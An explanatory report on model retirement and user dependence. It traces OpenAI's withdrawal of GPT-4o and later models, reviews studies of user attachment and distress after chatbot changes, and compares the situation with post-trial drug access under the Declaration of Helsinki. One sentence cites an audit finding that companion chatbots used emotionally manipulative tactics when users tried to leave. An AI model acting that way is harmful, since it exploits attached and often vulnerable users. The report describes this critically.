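# What developers owe dependent users when they retire a chatbot model

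## How a chatbot model is retired, and the case of GPT-4o

A chatbot like OpenAI's ChatGPT produces its replies with a model, a fixed version of a trained AI system, such as GPT-4o or GPT-5.1. Chatbot companies release new models every few months and withdraw older ones, usually while some people still use them. Most of those people probably switch without much trouble, but the withdrawal is a loss for those who have arranged their work around the old model's behaviour or have grown fond of it.

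### The model and the app around it

A model consists of its weights, the stored numbers that training produces. Whoever holds the weights can run the model again, given suitable hardware. The app provides everything else a user sees, including the text box, the saved conversations, the subscription and often a menu of models. In November 2026, paying ChatGPT users could choose GPT-6 or the older GPT-5.6 Sol, while free users got a cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Subscribers who had left the menu on "Latest" moved to GPT-6 automatically, and those who had chosen GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on it. Many people therefore use a model that they didn't choose and may not be able to name.

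OpenAI also sells access through an API, the interface that other companies' software uses to call a model. A shop's customer-service assistant may run on GPT-4o without any mention of it on the shop's website.

Developers withdraw a model in two stages. They first deprecate it, which means they announce that it will be withdrawn but keep it working until a stated date. They then retire it, which means it is no longer available. OpenAI's API documentation separates these stages, listing a model as "active", then "deprecated", then "shutdown", its word for retirement. OpenAI (2026) used the terms more loosely in its announcement of 29 January 2026, writing that it had "first deprecated" GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out. ChatGPT users lost access to GPT-4o at that point, so it was retired rather than deprecated.

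A model's retirement looks different depending on where a person uses it. In the app, the model disappears from the menu, but old conversations stay intact and a newer model answers the next message, even in a conversation that has run for a year. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it moved existing conversations to the nearest equivalents in the GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 series, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. It did the same with custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions.

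Each request to the API names a model, for example "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", and after the shutdown date the standard API rejects requests with that name. Software that sends them fails until a programmer puts in another name, and the software may behave differently afterwards. OpenAI also shuts down fine-tuned versions, which customers have trained further on their own examples, on the same schedule as the underlying model. The company emails customers who are actively using a deprecated model, but those customers are the firms that write the software. The people who use the software hear about the change only if the firm tells them.

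Model names are also less fixed in the app than in the API. A date in an API name marks one frozen version, but OpenAI can change a model in the app without renaming it. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one such change, made in August 2026 to make the model more reliable with facts and its answers more focused. App users can therefore lose a behaviour they liked even when no model is retired.

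### Why companies withdraw models

Companies retire models mainly because of the cost of keeping them ready to use. To answer anything, a model needs its weights loaded in the memory of specialised chips, and a large model fills many chips. Even a model with few users needs machines available day and night, and engineers to keep it working as the software around it changes. Costs therefore grow with the number of models a company keeps running, as well as with the number of messages it handles. Chips are also scarce, and a machine holding one model is not free to serve another.

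OpenAI releases and retires models frequently. The tracking site endoflife.date lists seven new OpenAI models between 26 October and 19 November 2026, some for text and others for images or speech. OpenAI's list of API models it plans to shut down between 1 December 2026 and 1 April 2027 has more than thirty entries.

OpenAI's explanations are short and mostly consistent with this account. In May 2026, its *Model Release Notes* announced the end of two ChatGPT models, o3 and GPT-4.5, citing their "limited usage" and a wish to "better serve our newer, most capable models". An email to API customers the same year, which a reader copied to OpenAI's developer forum under the title *Deprecation notice*, gave the aim as "to improve reliability and simplify model selection". The API documentation refers to the launch of "safer and more capable models".

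Newer models can also be cheaper for the same work. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as telling CNBC that GPT-5.6 Sol was 54% more token-efficient on agentic coding tasks, meaning that it did programming work using fewer tokens, the small units of text that models process. That is a good argument for moving a programmer to the new model, but a weaker one for moving someone who used the old model to write fiction or to talk in the evenings, because coding efficiency doesn't measure anything that person cared about.

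None of these reasons requires deleting the model, and Caswell (2026) writes in *Where do old AI models go when they die?* that retirement "almost never means completely deleting the model". Companies remove some models from the app but keep running them behind the scenes, and at least one company keeps its old models in storage. OpenAI tells API developers that some of them may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. This matters for what a developer might owe, because a company that stops running a model for certain people can reverse that decision for as long as it keeps the weights.

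### Two ways of depending on a model

In this report, a dependent user is a person whose work, mood or daily life would be noticeably worse, at least for a time, without a particular model. People become dependent in two broad ways.

One kind is instrumental dependence, in which users rely on the model for tasks and routines built around its behaviour. A translator, for example, might spend months refining a page of instructions until GPT-4o produces drafts in the style a publisher wants. If a new model responds differently to the same instructions, the drafts no longer match that style, and the translator has to start adjusting the instructions again with a deadline near.

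The other is attachment, an emotional bond with a model or with a character it plays. Someone living alone might talk every night to a companion, a chatbot character they treat as a friend, whose jokes and turns of phrase come from GPT-4o. After the retirement, the character keeps its name and history but sounds like someone else.

Any model that produces the right drafts would, in principle, solve the translator's problem. It is much less clear what could replace the friend. In practice the two kinds of dependence mix, and it can be hard to tell which one is behind a complaint.

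### GPT-4o, from launch to last shutdown

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and over the following year it became ChatGPT's standard model. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and made it the default for everyone with an account. In its release notes, OpenAI described the change as a simplification, with a single system that would switch automatically between ways of answering and combine the best of the earlier models. GPT-4o disappeared from the menu as GPT-5 reached people's accounts.

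Users protested, and within days OpenAI gave GPT-4o back to paying subscribers. Researchers have since studied the users' reactions. OpenAI later said that "a subset of Plus and Pro users" (subscribers to its two main paid plans for individuals) needed more time to move important uses such as creative ideation to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. Needing time to switch is a clear case of instrumental dependence. Preferring the model's warmth is closer to attachment, though a person can like a friendly tone without being attached to the model.

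The reprieve lasted about six months. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and it gave three reasons:

- It had used the feedback to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had better personality and stronger support for creative work. Users could now choose a base style such as "Friendly" and adjust the amount of warmth and enthusiasm.
- The "vast majority" of use had moved to GPT-5.2, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.
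- Retiring older models would let the company concentrate on the ones most people use.

The company added that it knew the loss would frustrate some users and that it had not taken the decision lightly.

The first reason is the only one that concerns dependent users, and it is the least supported. OpenAI offered no evidence that the people who had asked for GPT-4o back were content with an adjustable successor. Those still selecting it in January could have chosen those successors from the same menu. OpenAI also did not say which users the 0.1% was a share of. If it meant everyone on ChatGPT, the base included many people on the free plan who could not have chosen GPT-4o. For every 100 million users, 0.1% is still 100,000 people a day. The figure is a fair argument about where to use computing capacity, but a poor guide to how much the remaining users stood to lose, since they had gone out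 of their way to keep using the model.

Harm to users does not appear among the stated reasons, although OpenAI was by then facing lawsuits over GPT-4o's effects on some of them.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, as announced, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and most of GPT-5. According to OpenAI, customers on the Business, Enterprise and Edu plans could use GPT-4o in their custom GPTs for seven more weeks, until 3 April. Nothing changed in the API for the time being, so companies could still build products on a model that ChatGPT subscribers could no longer use.

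On 14 October 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it would also shut down the two dated versions of GPT-4o still on its schedule, from August and November 2024. They will shut down on 14 January 2027, and OpenAI recommended GPT-6 Luna as their replacement. Several speech models with "4o" in their names have separate shutdown dates, the last in late February. GPT-4o will have been publicly available as a text model for about two years and eight months, but only through the API or third-party software for the final eleven months.

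### The retirements since

GPT-4o's retirement drew the most attention, but OpenAI has kept retiring ChatGPT models steadily, and the later ones were available for much less time.

| Model | Arrived | Left ChatGPT | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 13 February 2026 | 21 months, with a gap of some days |
| GPT-5 (Instant and Thinking) | August 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 6 months |
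| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 11 March 2026 | 4 months |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 14 October 2026 | under 6 months |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 23 December 2026 (planned) | 5½ months |

In January, OpenAI supported its case for retiring GPT-4o by naming GPT-5.1 as one of two models that feedback on GPT-4o had shaped. It then retired GPT-5.1 only 26 days after GPT-4o, so anyone who had moved from one to the other had to move again within weeks. OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 on every plan in the autumn, and Дорошенко remarked on its short life in *OpenAI відправляє GPT-5.5 «на пенсію» через пів року після релізу*, written for the Ukrainian technology site gagadget. Shorter lives may leave people less time to come to depend on any one model, but anyone who does depend on one faces the disruption two or three times a year.

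The next model to be retired is GPT-5.6 Sol. In a release note of 23 November 2026, which Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reproduces, OpenAI wrote that it was "targeting December 23" for removing the model from ordinary chat. As with GPT-4o, there are exceptions. For instance, workspaces that need their processing done in the United Arab Emirates keep a sister model, GPT-5.6 Terra, for now. Only days before the release note, OpenAI was telling users on a help page that the arrival of GPT-6 "does not retire older selectable models". This was technically accurate, since the retirement followed the release of GPT-6.2, but a subscriber who read it as a reason to stay with GPT-5.6 Sol would have had about a month to change plans.

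Complaints followed at once. Fans of GPT-5.6 called its replacement inferior, and one description of the change was "this is painful", according to Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*. In Spain, Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026) reported protests on X from people losing their favourite model. These reports show that some users minded, but not how many or what exactly they were losing. Still, OpenAI had introduced GPT-5.6 Sol for complex work in coding, research and science, whereas people praised GPT-4o for its warmth, so distress at a model's retirement is evidently not limited to GPT-4o.

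Most of this may be legally unremarkable. A ChatGPT subscriber pays for a plan, and OpenAI decides which models the plan includes. An API customer gets published notice periods. Neither arrangement promises permanent access to any particular model. But even a company that keeps to all its terms has offered a model to the public, earned money from its use, and had ample opportunity to see that some people were coming to rely on it. Does the company owe those people anything beyond what the contract requires when it takes the model away?

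## Finding out who depends on the model and what they lose

The number of dependent users and how badly the retirement would hurt them partly determine what a developer owes them. A developer can count a model's users from its logs, but most of what is known about the harm comes from outside researchers reading public posts. None of the main studies connects usage data with evidence of harm for the same people.

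### From 0.1% to a number of people

Getting from OpenAI's figure, that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, to a number of dependent users takes a short multiplication:

dependent users = people in the base × share choosing the model on a given day × total users of the model per daily user × share of those users who depend on it

OpenAI published only the second term. The table's values for the other terms are assumptions to show how the calculation works, not estimates.

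| | Base is everyone on ChatGPT that day | Base is subscribers who could pick the model |
|---|---|---|
| People in the base (assumed) | 500 million | 20 million |
| Choosing GPT-4o that day (0.1%) | 500,000 | 20,000 |
| Using it at all, if each opens it one day in three | 1.5 million | 60,000 |
| Dependent, if 1 in 20 users is | 75,000 | 3,000 |
| Dependent, if 1 in 2 users is | 750,000 | 30,000 |

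The estimates range from 3,000 to 750,000 people, all based on the same published percentage. Rounding alone could change the result threefold, because 0.1% could stand for anything between 0.05% and 0.15%. OpenAI could get the first three terms from its logs in an afternoon. It couldn't get the last one that way, because someone who opens GPT-4o every day out of habit looks much the same in the logs as someone who has no other regular conversation.

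The logs can also mislead about which model a person was talking to. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that, from September 2025, ChatGPT could pass a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model from the one the user had selected. A person could therefore count as a GPT-4o user on a day when another model answered the messages that mattered most to them. People who reach a model through another firm's software don't appear in a count of ChatGPT users.

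### What the GPT-4o protesters said they had lost

Public posts fill some of this gap, because people who are upset often explain why. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts on X, all carrying the hashtag #Keep4o and posted from 6 to 14 August 2025, around GPT-4o's first removal. Two researchers coded every post by hand. About 13% of the posts showed instrumental dependence and about 27% showed attachment. One creative professional described losing the model without notice as "a huge blow to business". Another user, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

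The percentages are shares of posts, so the 27% figure doesn't measure how many of GPT-4o's users were attached to it. Accounts averaged nearly four posts each, and people who lost nothing had little reason to use the hashtag. Nearly 60% of the posts fitted none of the researchers' categories.

Lai also examined what turned private losses into a protest, using word lists to compare posts about losing the choice of model with posts that didn't mention it. Claims about rights, consent or fair treatment appeared in 27.7% of the first group and 14.9% of the second. Such claims also appeared in just over half of the 31 posts that used words like "forced" or "imposed". Language of grief and attachment appeared in 19.3% of the first group and 13.4% of the second, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

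Lai takes this to suggest that the forced switch pushed people towards political demands. The figures fit that reading, but some overlap is unsurprising because complaints about choice and complaints about rights are similar. Either way, a developer shouldn't measure dependence by the volume of protest. Part of the anger may be about how the company removed the model, and someone who is grieving may not protest at all.

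Wu worked on a much larger scale, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. The period, August 2025 to March 2026, takes in GPT-4o's final departure from ChatGPT, when posting reached its peak. Wu had GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, sort the posts. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o:

- 37% cited trust or the continuity of a relationship
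- 31% cited the model's style or the quality of its replies
- 28% cited the lack of an equivalent
- 11% cited personal support and a shared history of working together

A post could count towards two reasons, and rights and the public interest were also common ones. Only 2% of all the posts clear enough to code were mainly about alternatives or how to switch. Wu has not finished checking the sorting. The checks so far cover only the reasons, on a sample of 200 posts with one human coder, so the percentages may change.

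In both studies, the two kinds of dependence often occurred together. In Lai's data, about half the posts showing instrumental dependence also showed attachment. In Wu's, 63% of the posts citing personal support and shared history also cited the relationship, although some of that overlap probably comes from including "shared history". A developer that sorted users into those who rely on the model for work and those who are attached to it, and planned separate help for each group, would misclassify many of them.

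How much attachment a researcher finds also depends on language and on the rules for counting. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, gathered 150 posts from the first 48 hours after the switch, 74 in Japanese and 76 in English. Attachment appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to culture, arguing that people in Japan see themselves more through their relationships, while English speakers turned to protest and jokes. That may be right, but the sample is small and nearly all from X, and Naito did not adjust for who was posting. Naito also put each post in a single category and, when in doubt, chose the more emotional one, which raises the attachment figures. Lai's figure for English posts from roughly the same week was 27%. Still, the gap between languages is large enough that a company watching only English-language complaints could badly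 misjudge the reaction elsewhere.

People also disagree about whether GPT-4o's successors were worse company. Users called them "cold" and "robotic". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tests such claims, and treats the users' campaign as grief at losing an attachment rather than a sober judgement that the models had got worse. Even if the successors are just as empathetic, users have still lost the particular model they were attached to.

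### When a companion changes or disappears

Attachment is easier to see in users of companion apps, because people use these apps for company. Much of the early evidence comes from two events in 2023.

The companion app Soulmate gave its users about a week's notice before it closed. For *Deletion, departure, death*, Jaime Banks (2024) asked 58 users open-ended questions in the days before and after the shutdown. Most described the loss as a death, either literally or metaphorically. Most also coped by saving what they could of the companion's personality to recreate it on another platform. Some users were only disappointed, while others were "deeply distraught", according to Syracuse University, where Banks works. Banks told Scientific American that users understood the companion wasn't a real person but regarded their feelings about the connection as real. Because Banks recruited through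 a user forum, the 58 were probably among the more committed users, and the study can't show how common any reaction was.

The other event was at Replika, a companion app on which roughly half the users had a romantic relationship with their chatbot. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika removed erotic role-play worldwide without warning, and companions that had flirted the day before answered "let's change the subject". In late March the company let people who had joined before February go back to the old version.

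De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to 141 a day after it. Total posts also quadrupled, so the fairer comparison is the negative share, which rose from about a quarter to well over a third. The share did not shift this way in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor updates in general explain the rise. Posts mentioning mental health problems went from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. Their share rose fivefold, but more than 99% of posts still did not mention such problems.

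It is harder to tell grief apart from annoyance at losing a good product. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing their companion and several other things, and to rate their disappointment and mourning separately out of 100. Replika scored 75 for disappointment, the same as a favourite app. It scored 64 for mourning, higher than any other product in the study but lower than a pet, which scored 75. A developer could easily include both ratings in its own survey. However, the users in this study were keen on Replika, since the researchers recruited them through its official channels, and they were predicting how they would react to a loss they had only imagined.

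The same team ran an experiment with 320 users of various companion apps, who imagined an update that made their companion cold and uninterested. Average mourning was 51 when the change was permanent and 39 when the company offered a way back to the original. But the offer raised mourning from 8 to 16 among people whose companion had not changed. The researchers suspect that it made people wonder what had secretly been altered.

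These findings apply only in part to a general assistant such as ChatGPT. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes later work by the same group that compared the Replika posts with reactions to the arrival of GPT-5. Both changes brought a backlash, but the Replika one produced more sadness, more signs of poor mental health and more talk of total loss. ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below every human relationship, whereas Replika users ranked their companion above everyone but close family. On both services, however, people who described the chatbot as an attachment figure were more likely to express poor mental health and a longing to have it back. Such people probably make up a smaller proportion of ChatGPT's users, but there could still be more of them because ChatGPT has far more users.

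### Why some people keep trying to undo the loss

Two people can react quite differently to losing the same model. To find out why, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied five Reddit communities devoted to chatbots and AI relationships. The team, at the MIT Media Lab, started with 307,717 usable posts. In a random sample of 500, 10% were about an ending, including endings that users chose. The researchers then used a language model to pick out posts likely to be about endings and analysed about 800 by hand, stopping when further posts added nothing new.

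The paper's figure of "over 80,000" posts about endings counts every post the language model flagged, but two-fifths of the flagged posts in the sample of 500 were about something else. Applying the hand-coded 10% to the whole collection would give roughly 31,000.

According to this analysis, how people explained the event to themselves shaped their reactions. Many saw the companion as separate from the company's technology, like a person living in a rented house. Those who blamed the company tended to think of the companion as intact but trapped behind new restrictions, while those who thought the companion itself had changed were more likely to treat it as gone. People who named the chatbot and called it "he" or "she" generally described more intense distress than those who called it "it".

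The most useful finding is that people who thought the loss could be reversed kept trying to reverse it. They pasted old conversations into new models, asked other users for workarounds, and started again when the result disappointed them. One wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain". People who saw the loss as final, or who had ended things themselves, tended to look back on it and move on. The contrast may be less sharp than this suggests, because the paper's summary lists repeated attempts at fixing under all seven patterns it identifies, including permanent loss.

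If the finding is right, uncertainty itself is a harm, and a company can add to it unintentionally. Anyone who remembered OpenAI bringing GPT-4o back in August 2025 had good reason to think the following February that enough pressure would work again.

In the Replika experiment, by contrast, a way back made people mourn less. Those people had a definite offer from the company, while many of those on Reddit had only a hope. A definite offer may soften a loss and a vague chance may prolong it, but neither study compares the two directly.

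### Distress across many disruptions

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt to measure distress. It lists 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company changed or ended a chatbot that people used for companionship, including GPT-4o's removal. For 19 of these, the researchers had enough Reddit data to follow the relevant communities from 90 days before the event to 14 days after, about 7.1 million posts and comments. Software classified each one for signs of distress such as anxiety, loneliness or suicidal thoughts.

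Their statistical model predicts each day's level of distress from what came before, and then looks for a break:

expected level = usual level + existing trend + movement in comparison forums + jump at the event + change in trend afterwards

The comparison forums were about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. They were included to control for anything affecting Reddit in general, such as a bad week in the news. The last two terms measure the disruption's apparent effect.

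On average, the odds that a post showed anxiety jumped by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal expression by 11.5%. These are relative changes, so if 20 in every 1,000 posts had shown suicidal expression beforehand, about 22 would have afterwards. That estimate is uncertain, and its 95% interval just includes no change. Stress then fell by about 0.4% a day relative to its earlier trend. At that pace, the initial jump would disappear in about 15 days, just after the study period ends.

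Events that took away something the relationship depended on had worse effects than those that only made the service less convenient. The jump in the odds of suicidal expression was 46% larger, and the jump for loneliness was 35% larger. The jump in loneliness was also 49% larger when the company offered no practical help with the change than when it offered some. There were 19 events, so a few unusual ones could change these comparisons substantially.

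Do and colleagues mostly included changes for which the press or the company had documented users' anger, so quiet changes are missing and the average probably overstates the effect of a typical update. The figures also describe forums rather than individuals. If people who were already unhappy post more after an event, the proportion of unhappy posts rises even though nobody feels worse. The study is good evidence that these communities become more distressed when a company takes a companion away, but it doesn't show how many people came to harm.

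### What the evidence leaves out

A developer deciding whether to retire a model would most like to know what share of its users will be noticeably worse off, and for how long. None of these studies can show that share, because their samples are made up of people who posted or volunteered.

Researchers also have not linked model retirements to clinical records of treatment or self-harm, and a post that reads as depressed is not a diagnosis. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, concludes that the available evidence doesn't establish emotional dependency on companion AI as a clinical disorder. Users' distress still matters, since people can suffer badly without having a disorder, but developers have no established threshold for deciding who is at risk.

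The studies also lack a proper comparison group of similar people who kept their model, so it is hard to say what the retirement caused. The review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey taken soon after Replika's change. Users who felt their companion had become someone else reported more mourning and worse mental health. The sense of loss may have damaged their mental health, or people already struggling may have been quicker to feel that the companion had changed.

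Hardly anyone has followed individuals over time. Hollis (2026) did so in *Tinged with Heartbreak*, corresponding for months with one person, an autistic businesswoman who lost her Replika companion to a software update.

A company can overestimate or underestimate users' distress. Public posts over-represent people who have strong feelings and the confidence to share them. But mourning a chatbot invites ridicule, and *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) warns that people may play down their distress because they expect others to judge them. A company that asks users only casually how they are may therefore miss their distress.

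### Better measures, and what they cost in privacy

The developer is far better placed than any outside researcher to fill these gaps, because it knows who uses the model and can contact them. Each way of filling the gaps has its own weakness.

| Measure | What it can show | Where it misleads | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage patterns, such as days of use or returns to the old model after trying the new one | How many people rely on the model heavily or avoid its successor | Heavy use can be mere habit, and a weekly user may depend on the model a great deal | Low for overall totals, much higher for a score attached to each account |
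| Support requests | Particular losses, such as a broken routine at work | Misses people who never write in, and rises with general anger | Moderate, since people wrote in to get help and not to be studied |
| Opt-in surveys | How much worse off people feel, and in what way | Misses people who don't answer, and some may exaggerate to save the model | Moderate, since answers about mood are sensitive but people choose to give them |
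| Automated scanning of conversations | Signs of attachment in people who would never fill in a survey | Software may mistake fiction or role-play for real feeling | High, since these are often the most private things a person has written |

Naito favours the less intrusive end of this range: measuring sustained daily use and repeated returns after a retirement notice, and running opt-in surveys about perceived loss, without inspecting what people wrote. That seems the right place to start. Usage totals alone can't identify dependence, but a company can use them to decide whom to ask.

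Before announcing a retirement, the developer could invite a random sample of the model's users, with extra places for heavy users, to join a study of how model changes affect people. It would ask about their mood, their work and how much they rely on the chatbot, and put the same questions to users of a model that is staying. It would then ask both groups again two weeks and three months after the retirement. If the first group gets worse and the second doesn't, the retirement is the likely cause. The questions should cover disappointment and mourning separately, and invitations should go out in every language with a sizeable number of users.

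The main threat to such a survey's accuracy is that many people won't reply. With 2,000 replies, the margin of error on a share of 20% is only about two percentage points. But suppose one person in ten replies, and 40% of those say they would be noticeably worse off. The true share could then be anywhere from 4%, if none of the people who didn't reply would be worse off, to 94%, if all of them would. Neither extreme is plausible, but a larger survey with the same response rate wouldn't narrow the range. Comparing how often the two groups used the model would help, and the company already has the usage records to do it.

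A regulator or other outside judge has no logs to work from. It could ask the company for totals by level of use, which identify nobody. It could also apply the four questions that Do and colleagues use to rate a planned change:

- Does it remove something that people's relationships with the chatbot rest on?
- Does it directly affect an especially vulnerable group, such as children?
- Has the company explained in advance what will happen and when?
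- Is it offering practical help?

Anyone can answer these questions from public information before the change happens, and two researchers who rated the 30 events independently agreed well. The answers can signal trouble but not how many people it will affect. The study found no clear difference for vulnerable groups, perhaps because it included so few events involving them, so the second question deserves less weight for now.

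A company could use a list of the people most attached to a chatbot to support them through its retirement, but it could just as easily use the list to sell them things or discourage them from leaving. De Freitas cites an audit of five major companion platforms that found all of them used emotionally manipulative tactics when users tried to say goodbye. A developer that measures dependence should therefore keep the results away from its marketing and product teams, and delete the individual records once the retirement is over.

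## What researchers owe participants when a trial ends

People in medicine have long debated what researchers owe a patient who does well on an experimental drug and then loses access to it when the trial ends. Users who depend on a chatbot face a similar loss when its developer retires the model, and counting the people who will be hurt doesn't settle what the developer owes them.

A clinical trial tests a treatment on volunteers for a fixed period, following a written plan called the protocol. A sponsor, often a drug company, pays for the trial, and researchers, many of them physicians, run it. When the trial ends, the researchers stop providing the drug. Regulators may take months or years to approve it, and until they do, a participant who improved on it usually can't get it without the sponsor's help.

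Antiretroviral drugs control HIV without curing it, so everyone in a trial of these drugs still needs treatment on the day it ends. Millum (2011), in *Post-Trial Access to Antiretrovirals*, noted that a 20-year-old starting the drugs in a rich country could expect to live another 43 years. In late 2007, only about 3 million of the 9.7 million people in poorer countries who urgently needed the drugs were getting them. A sponsor that promised to keep treating its participants in those countries might have to supply the drugs for decades, while a participant without such a promise might get no treatment.

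Patients and staff can find a trial hard even before it ends. *Who should pay for the continuity of post-trial health care treatments?* (2019) cites a study of staff who closed a trial and withdrew the treatment. Patients grew more anxious as the trial went on, and the staff felt torn between doing their best for each patient and doing the most good overall.

### How the rule changed from 2000 to 2024

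The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) contains the main international rule on post-trial access, which is the continued supply of a treatment to participants who still need it. Researchers and ethics committees rely widely on the Declaration, though it is not itself a law. The association, a federation of physicians' organisations, first adopted this set of principles for medical research in 1964 and added a clause on post-trial access in 2000.

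That first clause was the most generous. *Vulnerability, social value and the equitable sharing of benefits from research* (Kurihara, Greco and colleagues, 2024) quotes its promise that "every patient entered into the study should be assured of access" to the best methods the study had identified. The clause covered people who had taken a placebo as well as those who had taken the drug, but it didn't specify who had to supply the treatment or for how long.

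In 2004 the association added a note of clarification. The protocol now had to describe "post-trial access arrangements or other care", so that an ethics committee, the independent panel that reviews a trial before it starts, could consider them. This was much weaker than requiring an assurance, and the words "or other care" allowed arrangements that didn't include the drug. The 2008 version was similar, with access to the drug as one example of the benefits participants were entitled to share.

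The 2013 version of the Declaration of Helsinki again addressed the treatment itself, stating that sponsors, researchers and host-country governments "should make provisions" for participants who still needed a treatment that the trial had found beneficial. Palacios (2013), in *Post-trial access and the new version of the Declaration of Helsinki*, pointed out that the World Medical Association had never before asked governments to take responsibility. Palacios, a research manager at Brazil's Instituto Butantan, thought this realistic because an individual investigator has neither a stock of the drug nor the sponsor's full data on it. In October 2024 the association replaced "should" with "must" and divided the duties differently.

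Just before the association adopted the 2024 version, Kurihara and colleagues described the changes since 2000 as a downgrading, from an assurance to one more item for committees to review and for participants to accept or refuse. RedBioética UNESCO (2024), a Latin American bioethics network, also complained that the 2008 and 2013 versions had weakened protection, although it found the Declaration less problematic than other international standards.

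Kurihara and colleagues give two reasons for the retreat. Companies argued that they couldn't guarantee access straight after a trial, because approval takes time, and the association came to regard access as a duty of the state and not of the individual researcher. Latin American countries rejected the Declaration because they found the new rule too weak. The United States had also dropped the Declaration as a reference in its regulations, partly, according to Palacios, because of the stricter clause of 2000.

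The complaint about the size of the promise is fair. But the 2000 version made nobody in particular responsible for keeping it, and the 2024 version at least makes clear who has to act first.

### What paragraph 34 requires

The clause, now paragraph 34, requires sponsors and researchers to make their arrangements "in advance of a clinical trial", before anyone knows whether the drug works. The arrangements therefore have to be conditional, but the sponsor can budget for them, and volunteers who find them inadequate can refuse to join. After the trial, participants have much less leverage, because the sponsor already has its data.

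The duty covers "all participants who still need an intervention". Someone who has recovered, or who would do equally well on a widely available drug, arguably doesn't need the trial drug, even if they want to stay on it. The association doesn't define need or say who should judge it. It is also unclear whether a participant who took the placebo can "still need" a drug they have never had, though "all participants" suggests so.

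The trial must also have shown the treatment to be "beneficial and reasonably safe", with the safety condition added in 2024. These conditions set a lower bar than regulatory approval, which usually takes several trials, so the duty can begin while a drug is still experimental. But if "beneficial" refers to the trial's overall result, a person who does well on a drug that fails in the trial has no claim under paragraph 34 to more of it.

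Sponsors and researchers have to arrange the provisions, but a health system or a government may supply them. A sponsor could comply by getting a national health service to agree to take over on a certain date, but merely hoping that it will take over is not enough. There is no minimum period of supply, so it is unclear whether three months of a drug would be enough for someone who needs it for life.

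Participants must receive "specific information" about the post-trial plan as part of informed consent, the process in which they learn about the trial and agree to join. Kurihara and colleagues criticised the draft for not requiring the plan in the written consent form, since participants without a written plan may be unable to hold the sponsor to it. The adopted wording doesn't mention the form either.

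Exceptions need an ethics committee's approval, and the association gives no grounds for granting one. MRCT Center's *An EC/IRB Guide for Understanding Post-Trial Continued Access* (2025) tries to fill that gap. The centre, which belongs to Harvard and a Boston hospital, offers committees five criteria for deciding whether a trial calls for continued supply:

- The disease is serious or life-threatening, and stopping the drug could harm participants.
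- They have no suitable alternative.
- Physicians can't yet prescribe the drug for the condition.
- Continued supply won't endanger this trial or others.
- The results show that benefits outweigh risks for the participants as a group.

Each participant should also have completed the trial as intended, and the investigator should have discussed with them evidence that the drug does them more good than harm. If every criterion had to be met, the criteria would excuse far more than paragraph 34 seems to. Someone with a lasting but mild condition wouldn't qualify, and someone who did well but missed the last month might not either. The centre calls the criteria "interdependent", which suggests that committees should weigh them together.

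National law may not enforce any of this. In Britain, trials must follow the Declaration's principles, but the regulations don't make post-trial access a legal duty, according to the government's guidance, *Declaration of Helsinki and Clinical Trial Regulations alignment* (2026). Where following the Declaration strictly would be unworkable, the regulator expects sponsors to follow British law and record why they departed from the Declaration.

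### Reasons for continuing the supply

In *Reasons Why Post-Trial Access to Trial Drugs Should, or Need not be Ensured*, Sofaer and Strech (2011) found 75 publications that gave reasons for or against post-trial access. They sorted the reasons into 36 broad types and 235 narrow ones. No publication mentioned more than 22 of the broad types, so relying on one or two articles is likely to give an unbalanced view. Sofaer and Strech didn't grade the reasons, and some are much better than others.

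Reciprocity is one of the most common reasons given for continuing to supply treatment after a trial. Participants accept risk and inconvenience to produce knowledge that will mostly help other people, so they deserve something in return. Millum argues that the sponsor and the researchers who enlisted them owe this return, and future patients don't. If you clear an overgrown public path, the people who walk on it don't owe you wages, but someone who hired you to clear it does. Millum sees no reason to expect the fair reward for joining a particular trial to equal a lifetime of treatment. Reciprocity also seems a weak reason for further supply when someone ran little risk and has already gained a good deal from taking part.

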